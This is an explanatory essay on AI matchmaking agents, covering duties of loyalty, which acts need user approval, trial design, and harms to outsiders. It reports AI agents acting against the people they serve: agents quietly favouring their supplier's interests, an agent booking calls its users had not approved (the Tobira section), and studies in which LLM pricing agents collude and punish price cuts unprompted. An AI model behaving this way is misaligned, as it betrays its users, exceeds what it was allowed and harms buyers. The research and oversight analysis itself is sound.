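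The EU's AI Act treats systems that recruit or select workers as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which is already law, has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to recruitment. The rules clearly apply to an employer's screening agent, but it is less clear whether they would apply to an agent that helps a biologist find an unpaid co-author.

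### The case for a duty of loyalty

In many countries, a human agent owes her principal a duty of loyalty and may not secretly profit from the work. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) examines whether this applies to software, using the example of an agent told to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer identical phonographs, and the agent picks the more expensive one. If the company behind the agent gave it hidden instructions to favour a seller, the agent was working partly for that company. The law would forbid a human agent to profit secretly in this way but seems to allow it for an AI agent.

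A legal duty would help because users can rarely protect themselves. They can't read the hidden instructions, which models generally put ahead of the user's. Few participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment noticed the persuasion. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that conversational agents should at least disclose conflicts of interest, as financial advisers must. For example, if someone asked xAI's Grok about Elon Musk, it could remind them who owns it. If a conflict would seriously harm the user, the agent could decline to answer and explain why.

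Disclosure may achieve little. In the e-book experiment, more than half the people chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. This is an objection to a duty that requires only disclosure, but a duty that forbids the payment would still work.

Disloyalty is also hard to prove. The higher price reveals it in the phonograph case because the two phonographs are identical. Statisticians differ, so a supplier can always say that its agent valued Reyes for his experience. Courts could more easily enforce a ban on secret payments, since a payment leaves a record whether or not anyone can show that it did harm.

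A matchmaker may also represent both sides. If the registry's agent advises both the biologist and Reyes, it can't get the best terms for each of them. It could be loyal to both in choosing whom to introduce, then leave them to negotiate. A ban on payments from candidates would end some free services, which would hurt people who can't afford a subscription.

Loyalty to a principal can conflict with honesty towards everyone else. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test in which the chair of a conference committee asks an agent to explain a rejection without mentioning that reviewers suspected plagiarism. If the author asks directly about plagiarism, the agent should politely decline to discuss the committee's deliberations, which keeps the secret without lying. A sensible duty of loyalty would let the biologist's agent refuse to discuss why her last statistician left, but not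 claim that she never had one.

### What needs the principal's approval

However loyal the agent is, some acts do too much damage if it misjudges them. The biologist should approve these herself.

| Act | Why a mistake matters | What she should approve |
|---|---|---|
| First contact in her name | The other person learns that she is looking | The person and the message |
| Disclosure of a secret | She can't take it back | The exact fact and who will receive it |
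| A binding promise | She may have to keep it | The full terms, including authorship and dates |
| A payment | She may not recover the money | The amount and the recipient |
| A change to a firm requirement | It affects every later search | The new wording |

Agents can exchange anonymous questions without her approving each one, as long as they use text she has approved for that stage. She could deal with first contacts in a single weekly list, so that she is interrupted less often and can compare the candidates.

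Services can blur these limits even when they promise to respect them. On Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, Tobira's founder described it as a network where agents find clients and partners for their users. The company said nothing would move forward without both people's explicit approval. Five days after the launch, the founder celebrated an agent that had booked a client meeting while its user slept. He also described two other founders who didn't know about their call until the invitation appeared. They may have given some general permission beforehand, but neither had approved that call.

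A log lets the biologist check afterwards what her agent did. For each step, the log should record the time, the version of her profile, the candidates the agent considered, the messages it sent, any approval she gave and any payment linked to a candidate. Software outside the agent should write the log, so that the agent can't leave anything out. If a platform supplies the agent, someone other than the platform should keep a copy.

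Ordinary software can then compare every first contact and promise with her approvals. It will be worse at spotting a disclosure that has been paraphrased, so she should read some messages herself. If one message in ten reveals too much, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one such message.

An agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence than the record of its actions, because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what produced its choice. The prompt in *Loyal Agents* (2026) makes reasons easier to check by requiring the agent to cite a numbered piece of evidence for each one. To test whether sponsorship affected a ranking, the registry can delete the sponsor's name from the instructions and run the same search again.

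### Why accepted introductions are a poor measure

Suppliers will want to report how many introductions people accepted, because they can count acceptances immediately. But an agent can raise that number by proposing agreeable people, or people who would have met anyway. Suppose one agent makes ten introductions, people accept eight and one leads to a paper. Another makes four introductions, people accept two and both lead to papers. The first agent has the higher acceptance rate, 80% compared with 50%, but the second led to twice as many papers and wasted far less time.

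Tobira's own figures show how little one can learn from such counts. Its matchmaker at first produced 1,014 matches overnight, and some users thought they were under a spam attack. Others complained that it matched them with competitors who had the same problems. After five days, the company reported more than 4,200 conversations between agents and more than 30 confirmed matches, or about one match per 140 conversations. It didn't report what came of those matches or how many clients its users would have found without the matchmaker.

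To estimate that last number, a trial needs a *comparison group* of similar people who don't get the agent. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured.

### A meeting compared with a booklet

A good model for such a trial is Boudreau and colleagues' experiment at Harvard Medical School, which raised joint grant applications by an estimated 75%. Up to $800,000 was available for new uses of medical imaging, and anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events. The researchers randomly assigned 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. In each room, half the people stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped.

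Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with all the participants' contact details and posters. Pairs from different rooms therefore had much the same written information as pairs from the same room, but they had not shared a poster session. In Northeastern University's *Why one researcher is putting science and innovation under the microscope*, Boudreau concluded that "There are limits to what a database can convey." An agent that only circulates profiles is more like the booklet than a shared poster session.

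Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together. Based on the rate for pairs from different rooms, about 11 would have done so without the session, so the session probably added about eight. Without a comparison group, an organiser might have credited the session with all 19.

With so few joint applications, the estimate is uncertain. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, but their basic comparison is significant only at the 10% level, so a 95% interval should include zero. The effect is plausible but could easily be much smaller than 75%.

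The experiment also didn't establish that the additional collaborations were good. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications from same-room pairs and other pairs, and the researchers didn't track later publications.

### When AI conducts the interview

Jabarian and Henkel followed people further, working with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, to randomly assign 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or the AI. The AI told applicants it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

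Of the applicants with an AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those with a human one, a relative increase of 12%, or about one more offer per 97 applicants. The number who started work rose by 18%, and the number still employed after a month by 17%. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were also 6% more likely to be in the job a month later, so the AI did more than increase the number of offers. Jabarian and Henkel also report in a 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

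The AI covered slightly more of the required topics, which may explain part of the result. But recruiters judged their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other, so they may have been more generous to applicants they hadn't met. Better retention among those who accepted is some evidence against this, but doesn't rule it out.

Applicants seemed content with the AI interviewer. Given the choice, 78% picked it, although 5% of those assigned to it ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview, so the AI shifted some work instead of removing it.

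The trial was large, and the partner firm had no role in the analysis. After it ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm, which he disclosed, so a replication by researchers with no tie to the firm would be useful. More importantly for matchmaking, the AI worked for the employer and questioned people who had already applied. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can collect useful information about candidates, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent can find the right ones.

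### A trial of the biologist's agent

A registry could test its agent on researchers who are looking for a collaborator. It would randomly give half of them the agent and the other half the ordinary search page. Both groups should write the same kind of profile and get the same monthly reminder, since getting reminders and thinking about the project while writing a profile might help by themselves.

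The main outcome would be whether a participant has an active collaboration with someone new six months later. A collaboration would count only if both people separately confirm that they worked on it in the past month and they have produced something, such as an analysis plan or a draft. Someone who doesn't know which group the participant was in should judge whether it counts. The trial should also record the hours both sides spent, including those spent by statisticians who said no, and whether results differ by sex, ethnicity or seniority.

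The registry should publish this plan in advance so that it can't later switch to a more flattering outcome. Jabarian and Henkel registered theirs publicly as *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025).

Suppose 10% of the comparison group would find a collaborator and the registry wants to detect a rise to 15%. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

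where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 = 682

If a fifth of participants stop answering, the registry has to recruit about 853 per group, or 1,700 in total.

The same formula suggests why the Harvard result was so uncertain. Detecting a rise from 0.16% to 0.28% would take about 24,000 pairs in each group, even if the pairs were independent. Boudreau and colleagues had fewer than 27,000 pairs in total, and only a quarter of those were in the same room.

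The registry must count everyone it offered the agent to, not just those who used it, because people who use an agent are probably keener to begin with. Low use can mean that a trial needs many more people. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments on real job openings in which only about a quarter of invited applicants completed a 30-to-40-minute AI interview. If a quarter of researchers used the agent and it raised their success rate by five percentage points, the difference between the groups would shrink to 1.25 points. The trial would then need about 9,500 people per group instead of 682.

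No individual user could run such a trial. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to rely on benchmarks and word of mouth, and warn that suppliers may tune their agents to the benchmarks. A research funder would be better suited to run the trial, since it wants good collaborations and doesn't sell the agent.

### When one match takes another person's place

Even a large randomized trial can give the wrong answer if participants compete for the same partners. Suppose 100 biologists want a statistician, and only 30 statisticians have time, each for one project. Without agents, 30 biologists find one. Now half the biologists get agents, and 20 of them find a statistician, which leaves ten for the other half. The success rates are 40% and 20%, so the agent appears to double a biologist's chances. Yet there are still only 30 projects, and there would still be 30 if everybody had an agent, although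 the agents might improve the quality of the pairs.

A trial can also make an agent look less useful than it is, for example when a biologist with an agent passes a spare introduction to a colleague in the comparison group.

Boudreau and colleagues thought competition between pairs had little effect on their result, because collaborations were rare and people could join as many as they liked. In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, recruiters judged whether each applicant was good enough, so an offer to one applicant didn't necessarily prevent an offer to another.

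Where participants compete, the registry could correct for this by randomising whole communities. It would give the agent to everyone in some communities and nobody in others, then compare their overall success rates. In the example, both kinds of community would have 30 projects per 100 biologists, so the apparent benefit would disappear.

This takes more people, because members of a community tend to have similar results. The required number grows by a factor of

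1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of people per community and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between communities. With 50 people in each and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98. The trial then needs about 1,350 people per group, or 27 communities with the agent and 27 without. If ρ is 0.05, it needs 47 of each.

The registry could also give agents to only half the people in some communities. In the example, 20% of the biologists without agents in those communities would find a statistician, compared with 30% of biologists in communities with no agents. The difference measures the harm to people without agents.

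The trial only works if the communities are fairly separate. Cities might be separate enough for a dating service, but scientists collaborate across universities and countries. The registry would do better to group researchers by field and region, let the agents search freely, and record how often a match crosses a boundary. If it instead restricted each agent to its own community during the trial, it would be testing an agent that can't introduce the biologist to a statistician in another city.

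## Preventing matches that harm outsiders

Suppose only two companies can supply a hospital with a scanner. If they compete, the hospital will pay about €1 million. Their agents find that both would prefer a higher price and introduce them. The companies agree that one will bid €1.3 million and the other will bid more, and they split the extra €300,000 or so. This match meets the standard of consent because both companies approved the introduction, and the standard of stability because neither would prefer a different partner, but the hospital pays about €300,000 more than it would have if they had competed.

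Matching rules count only the participants' preferences. A thief and a buyer of stolen goods may suit each other perfectly, and a small group that plans to seize power may need only a few more people in the right positions. Economists use the term *externality* for a cost that a deal imposes on outsiders.

Some matches that harm outsiders should still be allowed. If the biologist and her statistician publish first, for example, a rival laboratory loses out. A registry therefore has to decide which harms are wrong, and people will disagree about some of them.

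### Searching without being seen

Someone who wants a partner for a crime can't advertise, because anyone who hears of the plan may report it. Suppose each person he approaches has a 5% chance of agreeing and a 10% chance of going to the police. His chance of finding a partner before someone reports him is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or one in three.

A private registry could remove most of this danger by revealing his wish only to someone with a matching wish, so that people who would have reported him never learn of it. His main remaining risk is that the match is a police officer. His first match is genuine 90% of the time if officers run one in ten of the matching profiles, but only half the time if they run half. A rule of one account per person would also limit how many profiles the police could run, unless the registry exempted them, and a secret police force could use the same exemption.

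The feature that helps him also protects a worker who wants to start a union, or a gay man in a country that would imprison him. Forethought, which proposed background networking, points out that tyrants have long tried to limit people's networks for this reason.

### Should anyone build it?

Forethought argues that if many people can read what others want, companies and governments can use the information for surveillance, harassment or exploitation, but if nobody can read it, criminals can collude. It suggests that a filter might control who sees what, but admits that it doesn't know the best solution. It still favours building some coordination tools for several reasons, though some of these support matchmaking more than others.

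One argument is that some uses seem safe. Forethought's examples are open tools for group discussion and for analysing organisations' rules. They don't include private matchmaking, so this argument gives little support for it.

Another argument is that somebody will build the technology anyway, probably with less care. This is convincing for ordinary matchmaking, since MoltMatch and Tobira already exist and people will pay for useful introductions. It is less convincing for a registry so private that even its operator can't see a conspiracy. Forethought expects its related proposal for confidential monitoring to need large investments that commercial incentives alone may not provide. If the most private registries need similar help, they may get built because a funder assumed they were inevitable and chose to support them.

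A careful registry also has to draw people away from careless ones. It might succeed, because a registry with few members finds few matches. If most honest people joined the careful registry, a criminal using a careless one would be matched mainly with police officers and other criminals, though he would still be better off than if neither registry existed.

Forethought also argues that better coordination would help people organise against those who misuse it. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions. The agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a single price for accepting the pollution. The argument has some force because large groups find it hardest to organise. Four firms form six pairs that might need to talk, while 10,000 residents form about 50 million. The firms probably know one another already, so easier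 searching saves the residents much more work.

But the residents have to know about the factory, and a price-fixing ring or a coup depends on its victims not knowing about it. Each resident still gains by letting the others pay for a lawyer. Krier argues for the idea but reports no trial of it, and he acknowledges the objection that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it after a bargain.

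The same software can also serve either side. In another of Krier's examples, homeowners privately enter the lowest price they would accept from a developer, and the software combines these into one offer. If the homeowners were competing firms and the developer their customer, this would be a cartel. Better coordination therefore probably helps large groups resist harms they can see, but there is little reason to expect it to stop secret plots. This is a reason to build open tools for large groups first and to be slower with very private ones.

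### What each safeguard gets wrong

| Safeguard | Typical errors | Whom it empowers |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded purposes | Misses harmful requests in innocent words and blocks lawful projects between rivals | Whoever writes the list |
| Screening inside the private system | Flags many innocent requests and misses people who learn what it looks for | Whoever trains the screen |
| Thresholds for human review | Misses harm that stays below the threshold, and tired reviewers miss more | The reviewers and their employer |
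| Records opened only by legal order | Usually comes too late to prevent harm, and the records can leak | Courts, or a government that controls them |
| Limits on who may join | Keeps out people without papers or contacts and admits respectable firms that fix prices | Existing members and issuers of credentials |

A list of *excluded purposes* works best when it names specific acts. "Agreeing on bids with a competitor" is clearer than "harmful coordination", which could mean many things. A ban on plans to remove the government would apply to an opposition party as well as a violent plot.

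*Screening* could run inside a trusted execution environment, so that a program reads every request but people see only the ones it flags. The difficulty is that harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and the screen wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. For each harmful request, the number of innocent requests it flags is

99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Even if the screen catches every harmful request, only about 1% of its flags are correct. If it catches half, reviewers see 200 innocent requests for each harmful one.

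A registry with 10 million requests a month would get about 10,100 flags. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take ten or eleven full-time staff. A large company could afford that, but strangers would read the private wishes of 10,000 innocent people every month. A journalist looking for whistleblowers, or a novelist who wants to talk to a former smuggler, is more likely to be flagged than someone who wants a tennis partner.

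A second screen that wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests would cut the 100 to one only if its errors were independent of the first screen's, which is unlikely if both are language models. Human reviewers can also get careless after clearing 99 innocent requests.

A flag should therefore pause an introduction and prompt a question, not a report to the police. The two scanner companies might answer that they want to develop a new detector together, which can be lawful. The *threshold for human review* should depend on the possible damage, so a faint suspicion is enough when it concerns a plot to kill people, but not when it concerns exaggerated qualifications.

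The registry could keep *records opened only by legal order*. It would encrypt them and split the key between itself, a court and an independent organisation, so that none of them could read the records alone. The records would help investigators and deter some people, but keeping them would remove the protection that comes from deleting failed negotiations. In a country without independent courts, the government could also use them as a list of its opponents. A registry in such a country should record as little as possible.

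*Limits on who may join* suit the biologist's registry, where admitting only working researchers already rules out most criminal uses. They do little to prevent price-fixing, because both scanner companies would pass any identity check.

### When rivals share an agent

American courts have begun to consider cases in which competitors use the same pricing software. Plaintiffs usually allege a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*, in which a central party, the hub, coordinates competitors, the spokes. They also have to show a *rim*, an agreement among the competitors themselves.

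The Third Circuit let a case proceed against Atlantic City hotels that used Cendyn's software, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that used software from the same supplier. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels To Proceed*, the Las Vegas plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, and using the same software wasn't enough to suggest an agreement.

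On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed a similar case against casino-hotels in Atlantic City to continue. The plaintiffs alleged that each hotel supplied private data and received price recommendations improved by its rivals' data. They also alleged that room rates rose while occupancy fell, which would be odd if the hotels were competing for guests. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos* reports that the claim could proceed even though the hotels adopted the software as much as fourteen years apart. The plaintiffs also didn't have to explain how the software used the data before they could demand documents.

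The hotels could reject recommendations but allegedly followed about 90% of them. An agent's operator therefore can't rely on the defence that its clients were free to say no. *United States*, Martino, Weiss and colleagues' note on the ruling, stresses that the court decided only that the allegations were plausible, not that anyone had broken the law. The court also said that independently using software to compete better isn't illegal in itself. *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, from PYMNTS, explains that courts differ on whether to treat such arrangements as automatically illegal, like ordinary price-fixing, or to weigh their harms against their benefits.

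RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, settled a case with the US government in November 2025. The settlement includes three years of outside monitoring, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025), and WSOC-TV reports that a judge has since approved it. RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. It also can't train its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The Department of Justice told the court that the company must not help landlords discuss pricing strategies with each other.

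That last term should worry anyone who runs a matching service for businesses, because such a service facilitates discussions. The settlement binds only RealPage, and none of these cases involved a matching agent. But a shared agent that has one scanner company's minimum bid of €1.2 million, and uses it when advising the other, looks a lot like the software described in the Atlantic City complaint.

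The operator should ask each company which markets it competes in and prevent its agent from using prices, bids or capacity to match it with competitors. A lawyer should see any proposed introduction between competitors before the companies do. Two hospitals can pool patient records for a study, but if they compete for nurses, their agents shouldn't compare wages.

### Agents that raised prices without being told to

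Companies may be able to keep prices high without being introduced to each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents set prices for competing products in a simulated market. They told each agent to maximise long-term profit, did not suggest collusion, and let the agents communicate only through their prices. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding price wars, it charged more. An August 2026 revision reports that the main result also holds with GPT-5.2.

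Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers, again without communication or any suggestion to collude. High prices are hard to sustain in such a market. If all four charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per round, but one that undercuts the others can earn 0.34 and leave them with 0.08. Lee measured collusion as

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

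Markets of four Claude agents reached 79% on this scale, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT agents made no extra profit, but only because they set prices above the monopoly level and lost customers, which is no better for buyers. These were each company's cheapest models, with reasoning set to a minimum, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models. Mixing models from different companies did not reliably reduce collusion.

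*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified conditions that weakened collusion. The researchers told agents how far ahead to plan but did not tell them to collude, and most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that plan far ahead | 22% |
| One that plans far ahead and one that doesn't | 10% |
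| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Three that plan far ahead | 36% |
| Four that plan far ahead | 11% |
| Five that plan far ahead | 3% |

How a company sets up its agent also affects pricing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could sustain high prices when they saw rivals' past prices and set a new price every round. Under neutral instructions, agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated less often moved towards competitive prices. The two designs differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing rivals' prices. Together with Keppo and colleagues' result, though, it supports the approach of the RealPage settlement, which restricts data instead of forbidding an outcome.

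Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, question whether high prices in such experiments amount to collusion. Cartel members punish anyone who cheats. To test for this, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and watched its rival. Of nine pricing agents that worked from prompts alone, without being told to collude or punish, only GPT-5.2 responded as an enforcer would. It matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Most of the others charged high prices because they followed crude rules, such as anchoring on the numbers in the prompt.

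This partly conflicts with Fish and colleagues' result for GPT-5.2, although Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter. Buyers pay too much whether agents collude or simply misread their market, but the two problems need different remedies, because punishing a cartel doesn't correct an agent's misreading.

Further training can teach agents to enforce collusion without being asked to. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match the cuts. In four of nine training runs, two copies of the trained model then kept prices high and made a 10% price cut unprofitable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that repeatedly improving agents' prompts also led to stable collusion, which carried over to new markets.

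None of these experiments tested matchmaking, but a matching service would give competitors a private channel, which most of the experiments lacked. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Pressure to make more profit increased collusion further, and oversight reduced it.

Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction, but Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt failed and outside enforcement worked. An operator that introduces competitors to each other should therefore check what happens to their prices afterwards.

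### People without a good agent

Agents can leave fewer statisticians available to biologists who search by themselves, and can also send so many requests that those biologists' own requests go unread. Suppose a statistician gets 200 requests a week, five of them from people without agents, and reads only 20. If he picks at random, he reads one request from someone without an agent every two weeks on average. If the registry reserves two of his 20 places for these requests, he reads two a week. But people with agents would then have a reason to hide that they use one, so a free basic agent for everyone would probably work better than a quota. A research funder or a public library could provide it.

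Making these agents free won't make their users equal. Forethought expects tools that use a lot of computing to help the wealthy most by default, since they can pay for more of it. A company's agent could question a thousand candidates while a student's agent questions ten.

Even models in the same price class can earn very different amounts. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini raised the market's prices, and its rivals profited by charging slightly less. A user couldn't have predicted these results from a general test of ability. Weak agents also attract others who exploit them. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers each learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents without agreeing to do so.

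Krier's factory example shows why giving everyone a good agent might not be enough. Suppose 1,000 residents of a rich district would each want €2,000 to accept the pollution, and 1,000 residents of a poor one would each accept €200 because they need the money. The factory's owner would build in the poor district, paying €200,000 instead of €2 million, even if both coalitions bargained perfectly. Krier proposes settling some community questions by equal votes instead of payments. That would help only if both districts voted on where the factory goes and people without agents could vote too.
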